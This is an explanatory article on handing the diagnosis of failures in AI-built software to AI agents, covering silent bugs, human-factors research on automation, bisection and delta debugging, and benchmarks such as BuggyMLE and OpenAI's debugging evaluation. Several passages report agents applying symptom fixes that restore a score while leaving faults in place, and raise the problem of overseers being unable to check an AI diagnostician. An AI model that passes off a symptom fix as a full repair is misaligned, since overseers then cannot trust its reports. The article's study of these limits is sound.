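# Using AI systems to diagnose failures of AI-built systems

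## What it means to hand diagnosis to an AI system

AI systems now write a large part of new software, including software that trains other AI systems, and some of it fails in ways nobody foresaw. Diagnosing a failure means reasoning back from the system's wrong behaviour to the defect that produced it. Traditionally, engineers who built the system or have run it for years do this work. When AI systems built the software, there may be no such engineers, and one answer is to give the diagnosis to an AI system too. Researchers who studied nuclear plants and aircraft were already arguing about part of this problem in the early 1980s, namely what happens to human understanding once machines take over the routine work.

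### A failure with no error message

In an invented example, a company uses a small AI model to sort customers' messages into forty categories. Every week it retrains the model. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, which are the correct categories supplied with the examples. The training pipeline is the software that collects the examples, runs the training and tests the result. AI systems wrote it, and no person has read the code. One Monday the new model sorts 84% of the test messages correctly, down from 91% the week before. The pipeline finished without an error message, and the loss, a running score of how wrong the model is on its training examples, fell about as it usually does.

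The trouble began in the spring, when an AI system rewrote the code that loads the data, though nobody at the company knows this yet. If a file exceeds a certain size, the new code shuffles the messages and their labels separately, so most messages end up with another message's label. No file was that large until this week.

The drop from 91% to 84% is the *failure*, the wrong behaviour that someone observes. The separate shuffling is a *fault*, a defect in the system. The *root cause* is the fault, or the combination of faults, whose removal would have prevented the failure. The AI system that rewrote the loader is the *builder*, and the person or machine that has to explain the failure is the *diagnostician*. Both AI systems here would be *agents*, which are language models that act in steps, using tools to do things such as read files, run code and query logs. A language model is a program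 that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text.

These definitions leave open how far back a diagnosis should go, such as whether it should explain why the builder wrote the loader that way and why no test caught it. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. It adds that the concept "serves to stop recursion", and that the stopping place depends on who is asking. The engineer on duty can stop at the shuffling, but a manager deciding whether to keep using the same builder has to go at least one step further. Several factors may also jointly produce a failure that none of them would produce alone, as *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who run large services, points out. For example,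 the loader did no harm until the large file arrived.

Engineers call this kind of fault a silent bug. It raises no error, and the measurements they watch look normal. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, reviews 28 published bugs in programs built on PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Nine were silent, and six of those were in the code around the model. One of the six was the separate shuffling of inputs and labels. In a second collection, a tool that examines only the model would also miss 15 of 18 silent training errors. The samples are small but consistent. Mature software has silent bugs too. *TTrace* (2025) reports three new ones, all confirmed by NVIDIA, in what were then the latest stable releases of two widely used training libraries.

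Silent bugs are hard to trace because their symptoms give little indication of where the cause is. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 resolved accuracy bugs in software that runs language models after training. Many showed up only as lower accuracy in the final results, though the cause could be in any layer underneath. In about half the cases, developers had to compare the faulty system with a reference system, which is slow manual work.

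Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a failure close to the invented case in the spring of 2026. Users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one cause was a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on. The bug got past several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it, and the staff took more than a week to find and confirm the root cause. Faults in training can last even longer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed some of the models' written reasoning to the function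 that scores them. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect three models.

### Restoring the service without knowing the cause

The company in the example could restore its service within minutes by switching back to last week's model. Engineers call this a rollback, and they can do it without knowing what went wrong. Avižienis and colleagues therefore divide recovery into two parts. Error handling removes the wrong state, for instance by returning to a saved earlier one. Fault handling stops the fault from acting again, and it includes diagnosis, which identifies the location and type of the cause.

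In an emergency, the repair should usually come first. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause, while saving logs and other evidence. This order is sensible, but it leaves the fault in place. Restoring last week's model helps the invented company, though restoring last week's pipeline would not, because the fault had been in it for months. If next week's files all happen to be small, the new model will work fine and everyone will think the problem has gone away.

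A repair can also hide the cause. Suppose the company tells an agent to get accuracy back above 90%, and the agent drops the large file from the training data. Accuracy may well recover, but the loader will still mix up the labels of the next large file. This is a symptom fix, a change that removes the visible failure but not its cause.

Sometimes a partial diagnosis is enough. In the same spring, Anthropic's engineers removed lines one at a time from Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, and reran a broader set of tests. They found that an instruction to keep answers short lowered performance on one test by 3%, so they removed it. Anthropic doesn't explain how a word limit made the coding worse, but the engineers only needed to know which line was responsible to fix the problem.

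People who delegate diagnosis to an AI system can see whether accuracy has recovered after a repair. It is much harder for them to tell whether the explanation that came with the repair is true, and a repair can work even when its explanation is wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats verification, diagnosis and correction as separate steps for this sort of reason. Checking that the system now behaves properly tests the correction, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the failure.

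### Skill, rule and knowledge

A checklist would probably not have found the shuffled labels, because nobody at the company had seen this failure before. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), a classic paper by Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes what people do when a problem isn't on the checklist. He came to the subject after helping to design a reactor control room and studying how technicians debug electronic circuits, according to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea.

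Rasmussen distinguished three levels of performance and illustrated all three with the same instrument, a meter that shows the flow through a pipe with a valve.

At the *skill-based* level, the operator corrects continuously and without conscious thought, as when keeping a needle on its mark. Diagnosis at this level is only noticing a drift. An engineer who has looked at hundreds of loss curves does something similar when she stops at one that seems off before she can say why. The comparison stretches Rasmussen's term a little, since he had bodily skills such as cycling in mind.

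At the *rule-based* level, the operator recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. For example, if the valve is closed and the needle is at the wrong mark, the rule is to recalibrate the meter. For the pipeline, a rule might be to look for missing or duplicate examples if accuracy falls after new data arrives. Whoever follows such a rule doesn't need to know why it works.

Suppose the operator has recalibrated the meter and the needle still stands at the wrong mark. No remaining rule covers this case, so the operator has to use an understanding of pipes and valves to work out why a working meter would show flow past a closed valve. Perhaps there is a leak. This is the *knowledge-based* level, where a person uses a mental model of how the system functions to predict what each possible cause would do. In the pipeline, an engineer might start from the fact that the loader treats large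 files differently, and reason that if it separated messages from labels in one large file, the model should do worse mainly on the categories that are common in that file. The engineer can then check whether it does.

Novel failures fall to this third level almost by definition, because rules come from earlier occasions, whether the operator's own or those of whoever wrote the procedure. Rasmussen argued that a familiar pattern on an instrument can call up an existing rule but cannot generate a new one or predict how the system will respond to a disturbance it has never had. He wrote that an operator might identify the state of a plant by recognizing a symptom, by consulting a decision table, or by "genuine diagnosis based on functional reasoning".

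People find it difficult to move up to the third level, and they resist it. Rasmussen's evidence is the testimony of operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. One told Congress that he had read a high gauge as a sign of too much coolant, as he had learned to do from the emergency procedure. The reactor was in fact losing coolant. Another said the crew kept trying to work out which procedure applied, when none had been written for what was happening.

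Knowledge-based reasoning also requires knowing both what a part does and what it is for. The part's behaviour explains how a failure happened, but it counts as a failure only because it conflicts with the part's purpose. Anyone who reads the loader's code can see that it shuffles twice, but recognising this as a fault requires knowing that each label belongs to a particular message. In an AI-built system, where the code or design came mostly from AI systems, the purpose may be recorded only in the instructions that somebody typed to the builder. People are also not especially good at this kind of reasoning. According to Rasmussen, they can attend to only a few elements of a problem at a time, so they favour chains of simple steps and seldom go back to try another path.

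### What automation does to the people who remain

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) asked who would still be able to do diagnostic reasoning in an automated plant. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This includes taking over when the automatic system meets conditions it cannot handle, so the operator's remaining cases are the hard ones.

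Meanwhile, the person has lost the practice that made hard cases manageable. People recall knowledge well only if they use it often. An operator's working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback on whether it was right, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She did not think simulators could fully solve this, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, though trainers can teach general strategies for solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training.

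Bainbridge's argument carries over fairly directly to AI agents, since the mechanism is the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects recent work on people who supervise agents, including reports of fading skill, approvals given without much attention, and developers who feel distant from code they are supposed to review. It adds a case that Bainbridge only touched on, in which someone who uses an agent for a task from the start may never acquire the expertise needed to take over. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early or self-reported.

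### The proposal, and two doubts

The proposal is to have a second AI system do the knowledge-based reasoning. The company in the example would give an agent the code, the logs and the two models, and ask it why accuracy fell. People would decide what to do with the answer, but they would no longer need to understand the pipeline well enough to work out the cause themselves.

The best reason to hand diagnosis to an AI system is that no human may ever have understood the AI-built system that failed. The plants Bainbridge described at least began with a generation of operators who had run them by hand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that, by Anthropic's own account, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. When no expert remembers why the code works as it does, the alternative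 to the agent is a person who opens it for the first time during the failure, and Google regards unfamiliarity with a system as what usually limits a new engineer.

Organisations differ in how well their people understand AI-written code. The Claude Code team combines automated checks and AI review with human approval for riskier changes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), so people there see some of the code that goes in. Understanding seems limited elsewhere. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure warrants some caution.

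There is some evidence that an agent can diagnose failures. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic gave two of its models the faulty change and the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew which change was to blame, and reviewing one suspect change is easier than starting from users' complaints. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that agents, too, can struggle to understand code. A model that has read many bug reports may also be mostly matching symptoms to remembered causes, which would be rule-based work on a very large scale. That would work for most failures but not for new ones, so benchmarks with unfamiliar code matter more here than a general record of fixing bugs.

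One doubt about handing diagnosis to an AI system is that it may share the builder's blind spots. If the builder treated shuffling messages and labels separately as harmless, a diagnostician built on the same model may do the same when it reads those lines. A correlated blind spot is a kind of fault that both systems miss together more often than they would by chance. Arrangements that invite this are common. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The usual remedy, an independent check, is an old idea. Avižienis and colleagues quote Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that separate and independent computers are the surest check on a calculation, and a more decisive one if they work by different methods. It is not obvious how much the methods of two language models differ.

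The other doubt is about who can check the agent's diagnosis. The company turned to an agent because no one there could explain the failure, so no one there is well placed to judge the agent's explanation. Another AI system could check the agent, but then someone would have to check that system too. Bainbridge raised an early form of this problem when she asked who notices that the alarm system has stopped working. She argued that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a person told to monitor those decisions has "an impossible task". A person could monitor the details, she added, but the computer would have to make its decisions by methods, and at a speed, that the person could follow, even where that was not the most efficient approach.

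## How an AI system works through a failure

An agent that diagnoses well follows much the same steps as a careful engineer. It states the symptom, reproduces it, gathers evidence, lists possible causes, runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them, narrows down where the fault is, proposes a cause, and reports what that cause doesn't explain. Some of these steps need only rules in Rasmussen's sense, while others need an understanding of how the system works.

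People often skip the middle steps. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) cites a study that counted what developers did in 15-second intervals. They inspected code in 832 intervals and stated or tested a hypothesis in 79.

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, had one AI agent plant faults in working machine-learning programs and had other agents repair them. Because the faults were seeded, meaning planted on purpose, the right diagnosis was known in advance. One was an off-by-one error in a label index, the number a program uses to look up a category. The program's validation score stayed at 0.953 while its test score fell to 0.017. A program computes its own validation score, using examples with known answers that it kept out of training. The test score comes from other examples, whose answers only the grader has.

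The fault and the two scores are real, but the other details and all the diagnostic steps below are invented for illustration. Suppose the model sorts records into seven categories and the score is the share it gets right. The model outputs a position in a list, and the code that writes the answer file looks up the category at that position. The faulty code takes the next category instead, or the first if the model chose the last. Every answer is still a valid category, so the file passes a format check. The program computes the validation score before the lookup, so the fault doesn't affect that score. Someone submits the file, gets a score of 0.017 and gives the problem to an agent.

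### From the symptom to a list of suspects

The agent should describe this symptom by saying that the program finishes without an error and scores 0.953 on validation but 0.017 on the test, when both should be about 0.95, rather than just saying "the model performs badly." To do so, it needs the exact scores, the score a working program should reach and, if possible, the date of the last good run.

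A rule can flag the gap between the scores, but someone who understands the score can also infer something about the cause. If the file held the right mix of categories in random order, it would score about 0.14 (one correct answer in seven), or higher if some categories were more common than others. A score of 0.017 is far worse than chance, so something is probably making the answers systematically wrong.

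An agent can also focus on the wrong symptom. In another BuggyMLE program, the seeded fault added random noise to the answers as the program wrote them out. The program's validation score was 0.804 instead of the expected 0.809. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, spent 43 turns on this gap, adjusting how the program processed text, and never opened the file with the fault. A threshold based on measured noise helps here. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training runs. The system measures how much a training step varies between two identical runs and how much it varies with the precision of the arithmetic. It counts a difference as a failure only if the difference is more than four times the larger of these variations.

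Next the agent has to reproduce the failure so that it can tell whether a change affects the outcome. This takes a shell, the exact versions of the code and data, and enough computing time. In the example, the agent has no answers for the test records, but it can run 1,000 validation records through the code that writes the answer file and score the output. That takes seconds, whereas retraining might take hours. A rule-based program can rerun a failing case, but finding a small substitute like this one requires knowing which parts of the program matter. Agents often don't look for one. According to *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on bugs in software spread over many machines, they can give up on experiments because they try to reproduce the entire incident instead of breaking it into small checks.

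Gathering evidence is mostly rule-based too. The agent needs logs, the history of earlier runs, the list of recent changes and, where it can get them, intermediate results. In the example it saves the model's raw output as well as the finished file. Plumbline has five tools that record what a training run did. Four of them slow the run down, so Amazon's agents switch those four on only when they rerun a failed job.

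Evidence can mislead the agent. When one processor in a large training job has a fault, the others wait for it, and their records show the waiting rather than the fault. The software that runs the agent may also shorten the output it sees. In BuggyMLE, this software keeps only the first 1,000 and last 3,000 characters of each result, so the agent misses an error message in the middle of a long log unless it searches for it. Many of the seeded faults also come with a code comment giving a plausible reason for the change. An AI builder may well leave similar comments beside its own mistakes, so the agent should check them like any other claim.

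Then the agent lists rival causes. Wu and colleagues listed the good practices that their seeded faults break, such as keeping validation records out of the training data, preparing training and test records in the same way, and keeping row numbers and predictions in the same order. An agent can work through such a list mechanically, and three of the four suspects below come from this one. If nobody has met the cause before, it won't be on any list, and the agent has to work out from the code what could produce a good validation score but a bad test score.

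| Rival cause | Experiment | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup takes the next category in the list | Send validation records through the code that writes the file and score the result, then move every category back one place and score it again | A very low score at first, then about 0.953 |
| The file puts predictions on the wrong rows | Compare the file with the model's raw predictions, row by row | Each category appears as often as before, but on different rows |
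| The program prepares test records differently from training records | Put the same records through both preparation routines | The two routines produce different numbers |
| Validation records were also in the training data | Remove the duplicates, retrain and score validation again | The validation score falls well below 0.953 |

The usual mistake at this point is to write down one cause instead of four. *DistDebug-Bench* reports that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis. If the first plausible piece of code did not cause the failure, they tend to elaborate their existing explanation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates, at each step, an agent's chance of eventually fixing a bug. For a spacing bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, the agent's chance fell from 9 in 32 at one step to 0 in 32 at the next, where it decided that a different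 part of the library must handle the spacing. Its only action at that step was a harmless search, so the drop came from committing to the wrong idea.

### Choosing the experiment

A good experiment gives different results for different suspected causes and takes little time. An agent can use information theory to compare experiments by how much uncertainty each would remove on average. If the four causes in the table are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is log2(4), or 2 bits. Removing duplicates and retraining separates the last cause from the other three. On average, that removes 2 − ¾ × log2(3), or about 0.81 bits, and it may take hours.

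The agent can score the file made from validation records, then move the categories back and score it again. This test has three possible outcomes. If the lookup is at fault, the first score is very low and moving the categories back restores it. If validation records were in the training data, the first score is 0.953, because the model has already seen these records. If either of the other causes is at fault, the first score is low and moving the categories back doesn't help. The test removes 1.5 bits of uncertainty in a few seconds, so the agent should run it first.

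The arithmetic is easy to automate, but the agent must also correctly predict what each cause would produce, and current models seem to be weak at this. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) seeded faults in the navigation software of simulated robots. One robot steered too weakly towards its route and also lacked a speed cap that should have slowed it in turns. Claude Opus 5.5, which could not see the code, sent the robot down a long straight. The robot peaked at 0.6 metres per second, its rated limit, so the model judged a missing cap unlikely. But a later line of code also limits the speed, so the robot would have reached the same peak with or without the cap. The model then blamed only the weak steering.

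Dan then gave four current models the same measurements of each faulty robot instead of letting them choose experiments. The measurements were selected so that only the true cause fitted all of them. The models named that cause on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks, and on 89 to 94 when they also got the simulator's output for every candidate cause. Replacing that output with the models' own predictions of it brought no detectable gain over the measurements alone. So the models could match results to predictions but could not reliably make the predictions, which is the knowledge-based part of the job. Real failures rarely come with a list of candidate causes and a simulator for each, but an agent can often run a suspected fault instead of predicting its effects. In the example, it could put an off-by-one error into a correct copy of the lookup and see what score comes out.

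Sometimes the agent first has to build a way to measure results. The program in the example cannot score a finished answer file, which is why nobody noticed the fault. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours on one processor to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. It describes three submissions whose agents built a way to measure before they acted. One agent had to find the best way to average 72 models. Scoring one candidate took about 190 seconds, so four hours would have allowed about 75 attempts. The agent packed the relevant parts of all 72 models into the processor's memory and cut the time to 0.38 seconds, enough for nearly 38,000 attempts.

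A second agent was removing connections from a language model to make it smaller. Its first attempt had a perplexity of 572, compared with 53.4 for the project's own method. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent traced the fault to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, which caused the removal step to use layer 31's data. Its final version had a perplexity of about 13. A third agent wrote a solver to find the highest score its task allowed.

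Most of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues classified did not show this behaviour. They chose these three for close reading and did not compare agents with and without instruments, so the cases don't show how much the habit helps.

### Narrowing the location

Suppose the program last produced a good answer file 1,000 changes ago. The agent can find the change that broke it much faster by starting in the middle than by testing every version since. If the version after change 500 works, a later change introduced the fault; otherwise, change 500 or an earlier one did. Either way, 500 changes remain to be checked. Each further test halves that number, so ten tests are enough (log2(1000) is about 9.97). This method is called bisection, and Git (2009), a widely used program for recording the versions of a codebase, has a command for it.

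Data on past bugs can shorten the search further, since bugs often come from recent changes. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a bug in the GCC compiler that could have come from any of 172,573 changes. Ordinary bisection found the responsible change in 18 tests, while a version that used data on the usual age of such bugs needed 10.

Bisection needs a version history, a shell and a test that passes or fails. The agent needs to understand the program only to choose the test, but bisection fails if the test is badly chosen. In the example, the validation score is 0.953 before and after the fault, so an agent that bisects on that score will find nothing and has to score the finished file instead. The pipeline that shuffled messages and labels separately would cause the same problem, because every version passes if the agent tests with small files.

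The results also have to be reliable. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Training scores vary from run to run, so the agent may have to repeat tests, and each repeat may mean training another model. Some versions may not run at all and have to be skipped. According to Git's manual, if a skipped version is right next to the one that introduced the fault, Git can't determine which of them introduced it.

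Bisection can also miss part of the cause when changes do harm only in combination. Suppose that, of eight changes, change 3 makes the model number its positions from 1 instead of 0, and change 6 deletes a line that converted between the two numberings where necessary. Each change is harmless alone, but together they produce the off-by-one error. Bisection would identify only change 6, where the failure first appears.

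*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced delta debugging, a method that looks for a minimal failure-causing set. This is a set of changes that produces the failure, but no longer does if any one of them is left out. The method splits the changes into halves and tests each half. If one half causes the failure alone, the search continues there. If the program works with each half alone, the failure must come from a combination of changes across the two, so the method searches each half while keeping the other applied. In Zeller's example, changes 3 and 6 together cause the failure.

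| Test | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails |
| 5 | 3 and 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails, so change 3 is involved |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6 | Fails |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Works, so change 6 is involved |

Real programs are harder to search because many combinations of changes won't build. In one case, a new release of the debugger GDB differed from the last by 178,000 lines. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) reports that the method split these into 8,721 pieces and found the one responsible in 470 tests. Keeping changes to the same function together reduced this to 97 tests, which took about four hours. Some knowledge of the program's structure can therefore save many tests, even though the search itself follows fixed rules.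 If each test required a one-hour training run, 97 tests would still take about four days.

For n changes, their later form of the algorithm needs about log2(n) tests at best and n² + 3n at worst, or just over a million for 1,000 changes. It guarantees only that no single change can be dropped from the answer, so dropping several at once might still leave a smaller set that fails.

Delta debugging also works on things other than code. Cleve and Zeller used it on a crash in the Mozilla browser and cut a sequence of 95 user actions to the 3 relevant to the crash, in 39 runs. An agent could shrink a week's training data the same way until only the oversized file was left.

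### Proposing a cause and accounting for the rest

After finding the lookup, the agent in the example still has to explain how it produces these particular numbers to complete the diagnosis. This is again knowledge-based work, and it requires the code and some record of what the code was meant to do, here the intended order of the categories. If the lookup moves every answer one place down the list, all the correct answers become wrong, and the only answers that become right are those where the model was wrong by exactly one place in the other direction. The model was wrong on about 4.7% of the records, so the test score should be no higher than about 0.047, and the actual score of 0.017 fits. The explanation also accounts for the validation score, which the program computes before the lookup.

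Poor training would explain the 0.017 but not the 0.953. To prove its own explanation, the agent would still have to remove the fault and check that the failure disappears, then put the fault back and check that the failure returns.

Last, the agent compares the repaired program's behavior with the expected behavior and reports any gap. Suppose the corrected file scored 0.90. The lookup would then explain most of the failure, and something else would account for the remaining gap of about five points. In one BuggyMLE program with ten seeded faults, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Wu and colleagues had trained on such repairs reduced the error score to 0.4289, close to the expected 0.4156. It inferred that there were probably more bugs. After reaching 0.4208, it noted that the score was still too high and continued until it had fixed all ten. A rule can do the subtraction if someone knows the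 healthy score, but perhaps nobody does for a new AI-built system. If the agent can't complete a comparison, it should say so. Plumbline's rules enforce this by recording the result as inconclusive or not evaluated, never as a pass.

### Blaming a coincidence, and stopping at the first improvement

Suppose someone upgraded a software library on the day the test score collapsed. The upgrade appears in the log just before the bad file, and upgrades do break programs, so an agent can write a convincing account without running anything. The way to check is to undo only the upgrade. In the example, the score would stay at 0.017. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* describes an agent that blamed an outside change in this way. It decided that a security fix in Python explained why a program could not connect through a proxy server. The agent's estimated chance of success fell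 from 6 in 16 to 2 in 24.

Even a change that looks harmful may have nothing to do with the failure. In the first version of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that about 27% of the changes meant to do damage had no material effect on the test score. They identified these in two stages, first undoing changes until the score recovered and then applying each change alone to the clean program. An agent can do the same if it has a working version. However, the second stage will miss a change that does harm only in combination with others.

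The other mistake is to stop at the first change that improves the score. In the example, nearly any change would improve it. Shuffling the answers at random would raise the score from 0.017 to at least 0.14, and giving every record the most common category would raise it at least as much. Less extreme versions of this mistake are common. On the BuggyMLE programs with ten faults, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the score in 64% of cases but fixed every fault in 14%.

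Dan's robots show why the score can recover while a fault remains. When Opus 5.5 was given the code, its repairs passed every hidden check on 49 of 50 tasks with two faults, but only 17 of those 49 repairs removed both faults. On the robot with weak steering and no speed cap, it corrected the steering but did not add the cap. The robot then drove properly, because the missing cap does no visible harm until something else makes the robot turn slowly.

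Of the 32 faults that Opus left behind, 18 were settings whose correct values the documentation did not give, so it would be unfair to blame careless diagnosis for all of them. When the documentation gave the correct form for every such hidden fault, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs. The instructions also seem to matter. Dan's prompt had asked for minimal fixes to the root cause, and when he dropped that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 successful repairs. People who delegate a diagnosis can write down what the system is supposed to do and ask for every departure from it, including those that cause no trouble yet.

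## How well current models debug unfamiliar machine-learning code

A program's score can recover while some of its faults remain, so to measure diagnosis, researchers need failures with known causes. They can collect bugs that people have already solved, or plant faults themselves. The best models now solve most single bugs of either kind, including many that took experienced researchers days, but they rarely fix every fault in a program that has five or ten.

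### Bugs that took researchers days

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which tests models on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. These bugs took the company's experienced researchers hours to days to solve. The model has to find and fix each bug, which often means searching a large codebase and working out from the experiment what went wrong. The evaluation also includes six auditing tasks. In these, the model has to rediscover bad behaviour in an AI model, or a flawed training environment, that OpenAI had found in real experiments, without being told what to look for.

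GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which is 32 of 41. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement from July, reports 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for the older GPT-5.5. Sol was the flagship at the time, but Terra, a smaller model at half the price, scored 67.8%. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability because it takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. Astra's score is below the level that the company treats as an indication of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, one of the risks it tracks.

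With 41 bugs, Astra's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 88%. Its lead over Sol is four bugs. If two equally good models differed on just four bugs, the same model would solve all four about one time in eight. The 28-point rise since GPT-5.5 is much harder to explain by chance. Some of the July scores don't correspond to a whole number of bugs, so OpenAI probably averages several attempts, which would make those scores a little steadier.

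Astra's 78% can't be fairly compared with the researchers' own score, which is 100% by construction because OpenAI chose bugs that they had solved. The set excludes bugs that they gave up on or never noticed, and noticing a silent bug is a large part of debugging it. The pass rate also doesn't show whether Astra reported that it had no answer for the nine bugs it failed or gave confident wrong explanations, which would be much worse for someone who had delegated the diagnosis.

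A low score can also result from a flawed test. OpenAI dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A, one of its earlier measures of self-improvement, after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Scores on it therefore understate what the models could do. If half the problems in a test are impossible, a model that solves 10% of all the problems has solved 20% of the solvable ones. Similarly, outside a test, an agent will not find a cause that shows up only in a log it has no permission to read, and its failure then reveals little about its ability.

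### From one planted fault to fifty

OpenAI's overall score doesn't show which kinds of bug a model fails on. Planted faults can show this better, because researchers can vary their number and type while keeping the program much the same. BuggyMLE, the source of the label-index example, takes this approach. Wu and colleagues built a working program of several files for each of 22 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An AI agent then planted faults wherever it found an opportunity, from the code that loads the data to the code that writes the answers.

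Every program comes in four versions. Three have 1, 5 and 10 faults, and nearly every one of these faults lowers the test score on its own. For the fourth, Wu and colleagues roughly doubled the program's size and planted 23 to 60 faults, about 49 on average.

The agent repairing the program gets a shell, a description of the competition and the score that the healthy program reaches. It doesn't get the healthy code, an error log or a list of possible causes. It has 40 to 80 turns, depending on the model and the version, and can rerun the program at any time.

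Wu and colleagues count a repair as full only if the score comes within 1% of the healthy code's score and the agent has fixed every planted fault. A second language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judges separately whether each fault was fixed. It compares the agent's code with a record of the planted change and how it did harm, and rejects changes that only hide the symptom. The main program must also still run the parts that contained faults, so an agent can't pass by writing a replacement that bypasses them. To check that every task in the first three versions was solvable, the team removed all the planted faults and confirmed that the original score came back.

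Claude Opus 5.5 made one attempt at each program, with these results:

| Faults in each program | Programs fully repaired | Individual faults fixed | Average share of the healthy score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 31.8% (7 of 22) | 82.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% (3 of 22) | 80.9% | 92.2% |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% (2 of 22) | 54.9% | 77.8% |

Opus did not fully repair 19 of the ten-fault programs, but the score still recovered in 11 of them. Someone looking only at the scores could not have told those 11 from the 3 programs that Opus fully repaired.

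Models have improved quickly at repairing single faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, repaired 6 of the 22 programs. Sonnet 5, from June, repaired 14, and Sonnet 5.5, from September, repaired 20. With five faults, the same models repaired 0, 1 and 6. The results probably understate what the Claude models can do, because Wu and colleagues switched off extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts. They left Google's Gemini models on their default thinking settings, so the benchmark doesn't compare the two companies' models fairly.

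In the version with about 49 faults, Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86.3% of the individual faults and Opus only 54.9%, yet Opus recovered more of the score, 77.8% against 64.3%. Choosing between the models by score would therefore favor the one that left far more faults. One reason for the mismatch is that a few remaining faults can cause most of the loss in score. Another is that Opus often improves a program in ways unrelated to the faults. In 9 of these 22 programs, its version ranked higher on Kaggle's leaderboard than the original without the faults.

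### Why several faults are so much harder

A program with five faults would be harder to repair fully than a program with one even if each fault were no harder to fix, since the agent has more chances to miss something. If Opus had an independent 95.5% chance of fixing each fault, it would fully repair 79% (0.955⁵) of the programs with five faults and 63% (0.955¹⁰) of those with ten, but it actually fully repaired 32% and 14%.

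Most of this gap arises because Opus fixed a smaller share of the faults when a program had more of them. With the rates from the table, the same calculation gives 0.827⁵, or 39%, for five faults and 0.809¹⁰, or 12%, for ten, close to the observed results. The question is therefore why Opus fixed 95.5% of faults that were alone in a program but only about 81% of those in programs with several.

Luck may explain some of it, because the 95.5% comes from only 22 faults. A model that fixes 80% of such faults in the long run would fix at least 21 of 22 about one time in twenty.

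The versions also contain different faults. Wu and colleagues made the easier versions by removing faults one at a time from a harder one, so the five-fault version contains the fault from the one-fault version and four others that Opus was never given alone. If Opus again fixed 21 of the 22 shared faults, it must have fixed about 70 of the 88 additional ones, or 80%. In that case, the presence of other faults would have made no difference, and the last fault left in each program would have been easier than the rest. Giving a model each of the ten faults alone and comparing its success with its success on the ten-fault version would test this.

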